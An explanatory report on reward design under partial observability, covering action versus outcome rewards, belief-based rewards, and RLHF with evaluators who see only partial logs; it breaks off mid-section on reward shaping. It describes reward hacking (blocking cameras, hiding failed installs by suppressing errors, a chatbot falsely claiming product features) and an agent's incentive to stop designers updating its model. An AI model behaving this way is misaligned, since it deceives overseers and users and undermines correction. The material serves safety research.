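# Rewarding actions or outcomes when results are hard to observe

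## What it means to reward an action or an outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to do more often whatever brought high rewards. Designers can base the reward on an outcome the agent brought about (the floor is clean) or on an action it took (it ran the vacuum over a dirty patch). Rewarding outcomes usually works when people can measure them well. If they can't, an agent can earn its reward by making the results look good, so designers start to consider rewarding actions instead.

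### A robot with two rooms

Researchers often explain these ideas with a cleaning robot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate a list of possible accidents. A minimal version appears in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. It has a vacuum cleaner and two locations, A and B, which this report calls rooms, and each is either clean or dirty.

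The state is everything that affects what happens next, which here is the robot's position and the dirt in each room. An observation is what the robot's sensors detect, which is the room it is in and whether that room has dirt, but nothing about the other room. The possible actions are to suck, move to the other room or do nothing. At step $t$, the state is $s_t$, the observation is $o_t$, the action is $a_t$, and the reward that follows the action is $r_t$. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule for picking an action based on what the robot has observed so far, such as "suck if this room is dirty, otherwise move".

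Rewards arrive one step at a time, but ordinary training aims at their sum over a whole run, or episode. This sum is the return. Designers usually discount it, so that a reward one step later counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of its face value, a reward two steps later for $\gamma^2$, and so on:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma$ close to 1 the distant future counts almost fully. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts.

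Suppose the robot gets one point per clean room at the end of every step, $\gamma$ is 0.9, clean rooms stay clean and the run never ends. The robot starts in A with both rooms dirty. Under the policy above, it sucks (1 point), moves to B (1 point), sucks again (2 points) and then gets 2 points on every later step. The return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 20 = 18.1.

The value function, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. No policy does better than 18.1 from this start, so 18.1 is also $V^*$, the value under the best policy. If the robot does nothing on its first step and then cleans properly, the same rewards arrive one step late, and the return falls to 0.9 × 18.1 = 16.29. The difference, −1.81, is the advantage of doing nothing in that state. In general, the advantage of an action is $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return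 from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on.

An advantage is assigned to a single action but depends on the results expected to follow it. Anyone who wants to reward actions for being useful is trying to estimate something like an advantage.

### Rules, foresight and hindsight

The overseer is the person or system that judges the agent and sets its rewards. The overseer sets an outcome reward by measuring what resulted from the agent's behaviour, and an action reward by judging what the agent did, at the step where the agent did it.

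The timing of a reward doesn't show whether it rewards an action or an outcome. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school arithmetic and treated each line of reasoning as an action. They built two kinds of scoring model, both of which gave a score after every line. The first kind was trained on labels that recorded whether the final answer was right, and the second on labels that recorded whether human annotators found the reasoning correct so far. The first kind rewards outcomes even though it scores every line, because a line with a mistake in it still gets a good label if the final answer is right.

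Action rewards themselves come in several sorts. Say the robot finds a small object under a desk and drops it in the bin. (Amodei and colleagues worry about exactly this, since a stray candy wrapper and a stray phone call for different treatment.)

The designer might have written a fixed rule in advance, such as one point for binning anything smaller than a matchbox. Nobody has to predict anything when the robot acts, but the rule also rewards binning a lost memory stick. Alternatively, the overseer could use judgement by foresight, which means looking at the object and forecasting whether anyone will miss it. With judgement by hindsight, the overseer would wait a week, ask around the office whether anyone has lost something, and only then score the throw.

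Grading in hindsight still gives the mark to an action, but the size of the mark depends on what happened afterwards. It is therefore partly an outcome reward, and two identical actions can get different marks. A robot that throws away only the belongings of people on holiday will get high marks, because the owners aren't there to notice.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from a machine-learning research non-profit, applies the same contrast to an automated business adviser. The adviser's designers can train it on business returns, which favours decisions that look good in hindsight, or train it to imitate decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor judges to be good beforehand. Ought expects most real systems to fall in between.

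*MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), describes a scale of methods between rewarding actions and rewarding outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer asks how they would finish the job themselves and whether this action would help. Further along, the overseer predicts how useful the action is, given that the agent will carry on with the job, or hands the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market. Further still, the overseer simulates the rest of the job. At the far end, the overseer lets everything play out in the real world and rewards the action according to the final result, which is essentially ordinary reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* rules out this last method, because it holds that no training signal should ever pass through a sequence in which the agent acts in the real world and the consequences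 unfold.

The case for hindsight rests on a weakness of foresight, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, put it into symbols. Their setting is a person who consults a chatbot and then acts on the advice. Let $z$ be the person's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the true state of the world, and $U(s,z)$ how well the person can expect to fare. In slightly simplified notation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\,[U(s,z)]$$

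The two formulas average the same quantity and differ only in where the probabilities come from. The first uses the person's own beliefs, $b$, which depend on $z$ and so on whatever the chatbot has just told them. The second uses a predictive model, $P$, whose internal state $w$ the designers can shield from the conversation. A chatbot can therefore raise the first average, but not the second, just by making the person more optimistic. "Hindsight" here means a simulated outcome that the evaluator sees before rating, which avoids the week's wait but is only as accurate as the simulator.

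### Three limits on what anyone can see

"Results are hard to observe" can mean at least three things, and they need different remedies.

The agent's sensors may miss part of the world. The two-room robot cannot sense the room it is not in, and an office robot's camera does not reach behind the cabinets. This limits how well the robot can clean. It also corrupts the reward if the designer computes the reward from the same camera, because a robot that loses points for every mess its camera detects can avoid the penalty by blocking the camera.

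The overseer may also see less than the agent does. Liang and colleagues studied this in their main experiment, in which a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on three products. The chatbot could read a table of every product's features, but the shoppers could not. A shopper's true utility was −1 for buying something that failed their requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at a good price. When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, the ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero. In one exchange, the trained chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when neither did. Another language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings, so the exact curves may differ for people. The ratings were forecasts of how well a purchase would turn out, and rewarding forecasts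 instead of outcomes does not help when the overseer bases them on information the agent controls.

The last limit is time, since a floor polish may look good for two years and then ruin the boards, too late for the result to be used in training. Ought gives weightier examples, such as multi-decade forecasts, government policy and the long-term effects of vaccines, where collecting outcome data ranges from expensive to impossible. Outcomes that take a lot of work to check pose much the same problem. Amodei and colleagues imagine that the true standard for an office robot is how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody will spend those hours on every training example, so the designers rely on signals that are easier to check, like whether the floor has visible dirt.

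Fixing one limit can make another worse. A better camera lets the robot clean more thoroughly, but if the overseer doesn't get the pictures, it also widens the gap between what the robot knows and what the overseer knows. Even if both could see every corner of the office today, neither would know about the floorboards.

### The textbook rule and what it takes for granted

However, *Intelligent Agents* gives the standard advice that designers should generally base a performance measure on what they want to be true of the environment, not on how they think the agent should behave. Lecturers still teach this with the same vacuum cleaner example, as in the slides for Drake University's *CS143*.

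The vacuum cleaner explains why. Suppose the designer pays for dirt collected over an eight-hour shift. A robot that maximises this will clean up, dump the dirt back on the floor, clean it up again and carry on like that all day. The chapter's alternative is one point for each clean square at each time step. In the two-room world, with one point per roomful of dirt under the first scheme and dumping taking one step, the returns come out as follows:

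| What earns points | Clean both rooms and stop | Clean A, dump, clean A again, forever |
|---|---|---|
| Each roomful of dirt collected | 1.81 | 5.26 |
| Each clean room at each step | 18.1 | 5.26 |

The pointless loop earns almost three times as much reward as doing the job if the reward is for the activity of cleaning, but far less if it is for clean rooms.

The advice is good, but it assumes that someone can tell whether the rooms are clean. Russell and Norvig (1995) conceded in a footnote to the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, that what you really want to measure is the cleanliness of the floor, which is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt. This difficulty is easy to miss because a performance measure can also be used just to discuss what a good robot would do, and then it can refer to the true state of every room without anyone having to look.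 When the measure is used as a training signal, an instrument or a person has to produce it at every step.

Suppose the only camera is in room A, and the designer gives the agent a point for every step on which A looks clean. This follows the rule as closely as the equipment allows. But the agent gets as many points for sweeping A's dirt into room B as for removing it, and none for cleaning B.

*Intelligent Agents* addresses one version of this danger. It says success should be judged by states of the environment, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself. But a fooled camera or a misled overseer can produce the same score without any self-delusion. When results are measured this poorly, rewarding the act of vacuuming in B may be better, despite the dumping problem, provided the overseer can see what the robot is doing.

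### Reward hacking, in one step or several

The dumping robot is an example of reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as achieving a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. They divide reward hacking into two kinds.

In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes one undesired action that gets a high reward. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a designer notices that cleaning success tends to rise with the amount of bleach used, and so rewards a robot for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain.

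In multi-step reward hacking, the policy follows an undesired strategy that earns a high return, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that return but not sufficient alone. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in a small simulated world where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent gains 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. An agent trained on the full return learns to block the camera with one box, then push both boxes into the hole and earn a point for each. Blocking the camera earns no points by itself, but the agent can't earn the second point without doing it.

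The dumping robot belongs here too, because dumping dirt earns nothing until the robot sucks it up again. This classification depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when a reward arrives or when the environment responds in a way the policy could react to. If the robot instead submitted a program for the whole shift and got a single score at the end, the same dumping would be a single-step hack.

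The split also explains a disagreement about hindsight. Telling a customer what they want to hear is a single-step hack, because one misleading answer earns the good rating, and simulated hindsight directly addresses it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Liang and colleagues' work and advise against using simulated hindsight for very capable future systems, because once rewards depend on outcomes again, even simulated ones, training can again reinforce chains of steps that lead to good-looking outcomes for reasons no overseer has understood. They would keep rewards based on foresight and deal with single-step hacks in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging. For a shopping assistant that answers a few questions, the evidence favours hindsight. The objection gets stronger as the agent's jobs get longer, because a long job gives the agent more chances to arrange what the overseer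 will later find.

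## Computing a reward from beliefs about what cannot be seen

If a robot's reward depends on how many messes it sees, the robot can do as well by closing its eyes as by cleaning. Reinforcement learning commonly assumes that an agent experiences its reward directly, even when it sees only part of its environment. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to this assumption, which fails for a goal like a clean office.

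They add that, in principle, any true objective has an equivalent reward that depends only on the agent's actions and observations, so a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the true objective. This result comes from planning theory. But they warn that such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

### Keeping track of a hidden world

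The derivation starts from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model of an agent with limited sensors. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took this model from operations research and applied it to AI problems, such as a robot finding its way around a large office building. Three functions describe the world:

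- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent observes $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the true reward, on average, for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

*Quantum POMDPs* (Barry, Barry and Aaronson, 2014) points out that the agent earns $R$ according to the actual state of the world but does not observe how much it has earned.

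Since the agent can't see the state, it keeps a belief state, $b$, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to every state the world might be in. After each action and observation, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum is the probability of $s'$ before the agent accounts for the new observation. Multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to the states in which that observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the results add up to 1.

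Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction, and walls stop it at both ends. The agent starts with equal probabilities on the three squares that aren't the goal. It moves east and doesn't see the goal, so those probabilities become, from west to east, 10%, 45% and 45%. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though that square looks the same as the other two.

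A belief state computed this way contains all the information about the current state from the agent's past actions and observations, so remembering them as well could not improve the agent's performance.

### Paying for beliefs

The belief reward is the true reward averaged over the states the world might be in:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

To see why it is equivalent to the true reward, let $h_t$ be the history at step $t$, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. The belief $b_t(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given $h_t$. The agent has only $h_t$ to go on when it picks $a_t$, so its choice reveals nothing more about the state. The average of $R(s_t,a_t)$ over all the situations that share a history and an action is therefore $\rho(b_t,a_t)$. Averaging over histories as well gives

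$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_t,a_t)\mid h_t,a_t\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \rho(b_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The left side is the expected true return and the right side is the expected belief return. They are equal for every policy, including policies that cover the camera, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. And because $b_t$ depends only on past actions and observations, so does $\rho$. (The equality holds on average. In a single run, the agent may get a good belief reward when the office is in fact filthy.)

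Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this reward function may seem strange, because the agent appears to be rewarded merely for believing that things are fine. They answer that the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, so they match the real frequencies. The agent therefore can't become more optimistic without evidence that justifies it.

### One mess, with eyes open or closed

A small example shows what this does to the robot that closes its eyes. Suppose a room has a mess in it with probability 0.5. Cleaning costs 2 points whether or not there is anything to clean, and a mess left behind costs 10. Looking is free. Here are the expected results of the robot's four sensible plans:

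| Plan | True objective | Charge only for messes seen | Belief reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close eyes, do nothing | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Close eyes, clean anyway | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Look, clean if there is a mess | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Look, do nothing | −5 | −5 | −5 |

If the designer penalizes the robot only for messes it sees, its best plan is to close its eyes, which avoids any penalty but has a true value of −5. Under the belief reward, the robot with closed eyes still believes there is a mess with probability 0.5, so it receives a penalty of 0.5 × 10 = 5 for leaving the room alone. Its best plan is then to look, and clean if necessary.

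Looking is worth 1 point here because half the time it saves the robot from cleaning a room that is already clean, so the designer didn't have to add a bonus for it. If opening its eyes lost the robot more than 1 point, it would do better to clean without looking, and its belief reward would also be higher for doing so.

The protection comes from the observation function, $O$. With its eyes open, the robot always sees a mess if there is one, so seeing nothing lowers the probability of a mess to 0. With its eyes closed, it sees nothing in either case, so the probability stays at 0.5. If whoever computes the reward ignores this difference and treats "nothing seen" as "nothing there", the probability of a mess drops to 0 as soon as the robot shuts its eyes. The plan of doing nothing then scores 0 again, so the hack works.

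A less crude error can have the same effect. If the reward calculation uses a mess probability of $q$ when the robot's eyes are closed, then closing them and doing nothing scores −10$q$, which is better than looking and cleaning whenever $q$ is below 0.1. This is true whether $q$ is too low because someone forgot about the closed eyes or because they underestimated how often people spill coffee. In this example the estimate can be five times too low before the best plan changes, but the margin may be smaller in other cases.

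The example also shows how the belief reward falls between rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions. If the robot always saw the whole room, the belief reward would measure whether the room was clean. If it saw nothing, the belief reward would be an action reward, set by how much each action should help on average, with 2 points off for cleaning and 5 points off for doing nothing. With partial sight, the reward is based on evidence about the result where there is any, and otherwise on predictions from the action.

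### Why designers rarely use it

The first requirement is a correct model of the world (all of $T$ and $O$) and the true reward, $R$, for every possible state. The example needs only a handful of numbers, but for a real office the designer would need to know how fast dirt builds up in each room, how often the vacuum misses some, and how likely a shadow is to register as a stain on the camera. A designer who knew all this and could list the states would have solved much of the original problem.

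The reward also depends on the whole history. When the two-room robot is in room A with a clean floor in front of it, its reward should depend on whether it vacuumed room B ten minutes ago or several days ago. Two moments with the same camera image and the same action can therefore require different rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a more general form of this difficulty in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which examines when rewards can represent a goal. They start from a goal that assigns a value to every possible history. One can always convert such a goal into step-by-step rewards by setting each step's reward to the change in the history's value. But they note that this may require complete memory of the history, and that an agent or outside observer with limited resources may be unable to compute these rewards.

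The belief state removes the need to store the history, but it can be enormous itself. An office with 30 rooms, each clean or dirty, has more than a billion possible patterns of dirt, and each pattern needs its own probability. If the rooms get dirty independently, 30 probabilities are enough. They are not enough if, for example, the robot might have tracked mud from one room into several others.

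Finding the best policy is harder still. In their summary of known results, Barry and colleagues report that deciding whether a POMDP has a policy of at least a given value is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. With no limit on the number of steps, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

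The number of possible plans grows quickly even for the two-room robot, which has three actions and four possible observations (either room, clean or dirty). A plan consists of an action and then, for each possible observation, a plan for the remaining steps. This allows 3 plans for one step, 243 for two steps and over 10 billion for three. Kaelbling and colleagues reduce the work by discarding plans that are never best, which usually eliminates many of them. Reinforcement learning avoids enumerating plans because the agent learns by trial and error, but somebody still has to compute the belief at every step to calculate the reward.

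### Beliefs that the agent learns for itself

One shortcut is to let the agent learn the model. Many agents already learn to predict their future observations, and the predictor's internal state can serve as a belief state. The designer writes a reward function that takes this state, instead of the camera image, as its input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a 2012 proposal by Bill Hibbard and analyse when it works.

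Their example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares. By visiting a particular square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, as if taping a picture to its camera lens. If the reward counts the diamonds in view, the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and standing by the goal. But the agent can also clear the fake diamonds from its view, and to predict what it will see afterwards, its model has to track where the real diamonds are. A reward computed from the model can therefore count real diamonds and ignore fake ones.

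This depends on the possibility that the agent will see the real diamonds at some point. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, in random or unfamiliar environments, a belief reward encourages the intended task only if observations sometimes reveal progress on it. Consider an office robot that sweeps dirt under a built-in cupboard that nobody will ever move. A model trained to predict camera images has no reason to represent this dirt, because it will never affect an image, and the reward can't charge for something the model leaves out. (A designer who wrote the model by hand could include the dirt, but this brings back all the work that learning was supposed to avoid.)

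When the agent can produce revealing observations, the designer can withhold the reward until the belief makes it clear that the task is complete. This gives the agent a reason to check. But the agent then gets no reward for good work it cannot confirm, so this approach works least well when results are slow to appear or permanently hidden.

The reward function also has to match the way the model encodes its beliefs. A model might represent 90% confidence that a room is clean as (0.9, 0.1) or as (0.1, 0.9). If further training switched the model from one encoding to the other, the same reward function would start rewarding dirty rooms. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that foresees such changes may have an incentive to stop its designers from updating the model. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in place lacks this incentive, as long as the reward function is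 fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

They also consider a reward that uses the full record of actions and observations directly. If some fixed policy does the task reliably, the designer can reward the agent only while it follows that policy, so the agent gains nothing by fooling the camera. This proves that a safe reward exists, but it is close to useless, because a designer who knew the policy could just install it. It is also about as close as a reward can get to judging actions alone. It fully protects the designer from misleading results but removes any chance that the agent will find a better method.

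### Tomatoes that look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small simulated worlds, includes an early test of the underlying problem. In this test, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them. At every step, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, and the agent earns reward for the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered, although nothing about them has changed. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are really watered.

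Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. In this type of world, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores. This was expected, since neither algorithm had a way to handle a misleading reward. A better learner given the same reward would only find the bucket sooner, so the test is now mainly of historical interest.

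They raised a fair objection to their own test: the agent cannot know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, like a switch for a sprinkler system. A reward based on beliefs would need this knowledge. Suppose the designer built in the drying rate and the fact that the bucket changes only what the agent sees. A tomato that was wet when the bucket went on would then count as wet with probability 0.97 after one step, about 0.5 after 23 steps and less than 0.05 after 100 steps, the maximum length of an episode. With the bucket on, the agent's reward would fall at the same rate as the tomatoes dried out, on average.

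### When the overseer sees less than the agent

So far, the agent has been unable to see everything relevant. In many current uses of AI, the agent can, but the person who rates it sees only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is widely used to train language models. In a simple form of RLHF, people say which of two runs they prefer, the designers infer a reward from these choices, and the agent trains on that reward.

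Let $\vec{s}$ be the full sequence of states in a run and $G(\vec{s})$ its true return. The human sees only a sequence of observations, $\vec{o}$, such as a log file, and forms a belief, $B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})$, about what might have happened. The human then judges the run by its expected return under that belief:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}'} B(\vec{s}' \mid \vec{o})\,G(\vec{s}')$$

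The model assumes that the human prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability $\sigma(\beta\,(G_{\text{obs},1} - G_{\text{obs},2}))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ measures how consistently the human picks the run that looks better. If each state always produces the same observation, then unlimited comparisons reveal $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant. Standard RLHF treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as the true return, so it favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$, written $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than the one with the highest average true return, $J$.

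This is the belief reward applied to whole runs, but without the guarantee that the beliefs are correct. Lang and colleagues show that if the human knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about the environment, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$ and the problem would disappear. Real evaluators don't know the policy, which keeps changing during training. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment were in a similar position when they rated a chatbot's advice before finding out what they had bought.

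Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure from the errors in the human's estimates. A run's overestimation error, $E^+$, is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or 0 if it doesn't. The underestimation error, $E^-$, is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$, or 0. Averaged over the runs that a policy produces, these become $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$. Then, compared with a reference policy:

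- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher $\bar{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$. It looks better partly because the human overestimates it more.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$. It gives up real value while correcting the human's underestimates.

Overjustification leaves the human better informed, but it can take time from more useful work. The paper's example is a PhD student with a one-hour weekly meeting, who could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. A student who spends the full hour on last week's work makes a more complete impression but gets less out of the meeting.

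Their main theorem is that if RLHF misses the truly best policy because another policy looks better, the policy it selects must show at least one of these failures. The reason is simple bookkeeping. For any policy,

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-.$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be higher. Either $\bar{E}^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or $\bar{E}^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. Training selects whichever behaviour leaves the more favourable evidence, and neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

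### A failed installation that nobody sees

In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs those drivers. The human sees only the log. The drivers are worth 1 point, a working copy of CUDA is worth 10 and a failed installation subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short piece of code that suppresses error messages. If it does this and the installation fails, the penalty is 6 instead of 5, because the human would rather know about the failure.

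Suppose that the installation works half the time. Suppose also that, when the log shows the drivers and nothing about CUDA, the human thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried and that it hid a failure. The human values such a log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. The agent's options after installing the drivers then come out as follows:

| What the agent does next | True return | Return as the human estimates it |
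|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Installs CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA, errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the option that suppresses errors, which is half a point worse than installing with errors visible but looks a full point better to the human. The human scores a visible failure at −4 but silence, which might hide a failure, at only −2. Suppressing errors would look worse only if the human put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in this example with simulated human feedback, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the theory predicted.

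An evaluator who knew that the agent always suppresses errors would assign a 100% probability of failure to a log without a CUDA message, because every such log then comes from a failure. The human's estimate of 50% is too low for this agent, though it would be reasonable for one that hadn't yet learned to suppress errors.

But making evaluators more suspicious can also lead RLHF to select a worse plan. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to stop after the drivers, which earns 1 point. If the human is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, they value stopping at −4.4. They correctly value an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt. The agent gives up 3.5 points to avoid appearing to hide something, which is overjustification.

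In another example, closer to the robot with its eyes closed, the agent should install NumPy, a Python library. The default log reports only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A working installation is worth 5 points. If the human is 90% confident that an empty log means success, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the installation, and the human credits it with 4.5 points for work it never did. If the human is only 10% confident, the agent learns to install NumPy with a long, detailed log that the human dislikes reading.

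### Correcting for what the overseer believes

If designers knew what the human believed after seeing each log, they could interpret the feedback better. For example, if the human praised a run in which the agent hid a failure, the designers would treat the praise as feedback on the run the human imagined. Lang and colleagues asked how much of the true return this could recover if the designers had unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the human's beliefs.

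Their answer is that the feedback leaves some changes to the return function undetectable. A candidate return function, $\tilde{G}$, fits all the feedback exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is any change, achievable by changing the rewards of states, that averages to zero under every belief the human might form. The constant is harmless because it doesn't affect which policy is best. $G'$ can be dangerous.

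In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the human considers the two cases equally likely. If the true return is 11 in both cases, the human gives the same feedback as if it were 1 without suppression and 21 with it, because both pairs average 11. An agent trained on the second pair would learn to suppress errors, even though the designers had modelled the human's beliefs perfectly. More feedback on the same kind of log would not help. In the NumPy example, the feedback leaves only the constant undetermined, so the designers can recover everything that matters.

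They tried the correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed, two for each example. It led to the best policy in all but one of the CUDA settings. The feedback was ambiguous in both CUDA settings, and they attribute the success in the other one to luck. They also prove that small errors in the model of the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. When the feedback is ambiguous, some return functions that fit it lead to worse behaviour than uncorrected RLHF does.

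These existence proofs use simulated humans in tiny worlds and don't show how often the failures occur in practice. The simplifications mostly make the problem look easier than it is. Real people don't hold probabilities over every possible sequence of events or choose between runs so consistently. The model also leaves out agents that describe their own results to the evaluator. Such descriptions let a language model influence the evaluator's beliefs much more directly than a log file does. The theorem about the two failures seems to be the most solid part, since it assumes little more than that evaluators judge what they see.

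*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses a more realistic model of the human, in which people think in terms of features such as "the floor is clean" or "something got broken". To compute the true return, multiply how strongly each feature is present by how much the human cares about it, then add up the results. The human's feedback is based on the same sum, but with the strengths the human believes the features have.

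Suppose an overseer sees a photo of a tidy office, believes that the floor is clean and nothing is broken, and gives 3 points. A second photo shows a clean floor and a broken mug, and the overseer gives −2. Designers who know these beliefs can infer that a clean floor is worth 3 and a breakage −5. If the robot later breaks a mug off camera, the overseer would still give 3 points, but the designers can work out that the run deserves −2. If no photo had ever shown a breakage, the feedback would have contained no information about how bad breakages are. Lang and Forré's general condition is similar. The ambiguity disappears if the beliefs produced by the observations linearly span all the combinations of features that can occur.

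However, the designers also need to know that the robot broke the mug. Modelling beliefs corrects the values inferred from feedback, but the designers need another way to establish what happened in each run. In a simulator, they can look it up. For a language model working on the open internet, finding out what happened may be the hardest part.

Nobody has a full list of the features that people use, either. Lang and Forré therefore allow the designers' model to differ from the human's beliefs, as long as it can represent every return function and every pattern of feedback that those beliefs allow. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, which may contain features that a linear map can translate into human ones. This proposal is preliminary, and their theoretical paper leaves experiments to future work.

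*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from Lang and colleagues' result and calls an agent's gain from the evaluator's limited view a deceptive advantage. It also notes that human evaluators may lack the time and capacity to assess a whole run. A complete log doesn't help much if the evaluator reads only the last 20 of its 10,000 lines. Lang and colleagues mention one remedy that avoids modelling anyone's beliefs and instead combines many cheap ratings based on partial views with fewer expensive ratings based on everything the agent did.

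## Paying for progress without changing the best behaviour

A reward can measure the right result and still be nearly useless for training because the agent almost never earns it. If a robot is rewarded only for finishing a long job and never finishes by chance, it can't learn the job by trial and error. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress. Psychologists call this shaping. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to B. F. Skinner, who found that training a rat to push a lever required rewarding any movement towards the lever.

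Progress is often easier to see than results, so rewards for progress also appeal to designers who can't measure results well. Whether these rewards help depends on how they affect the agent's best policy.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Even learning to balance was hard. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), reports that an agent penalised only for falling over needed about 500 falls to learn. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), and an agent steering at random would hardly ever reach it.

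So Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal, but they didn't penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Each lap took the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to the distant goal and then back again, so the agent earned reward on every lap without having to reach the goal.

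*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a robot footballer with the same problem. Its designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the robot learned to vibrate against the ball without trying to score.

### The theorem and its proof

The obvious repair is to charge the bicycle for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what the charge has to be. The designer gives every state a number, its potential $\Phi(s)$, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

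$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

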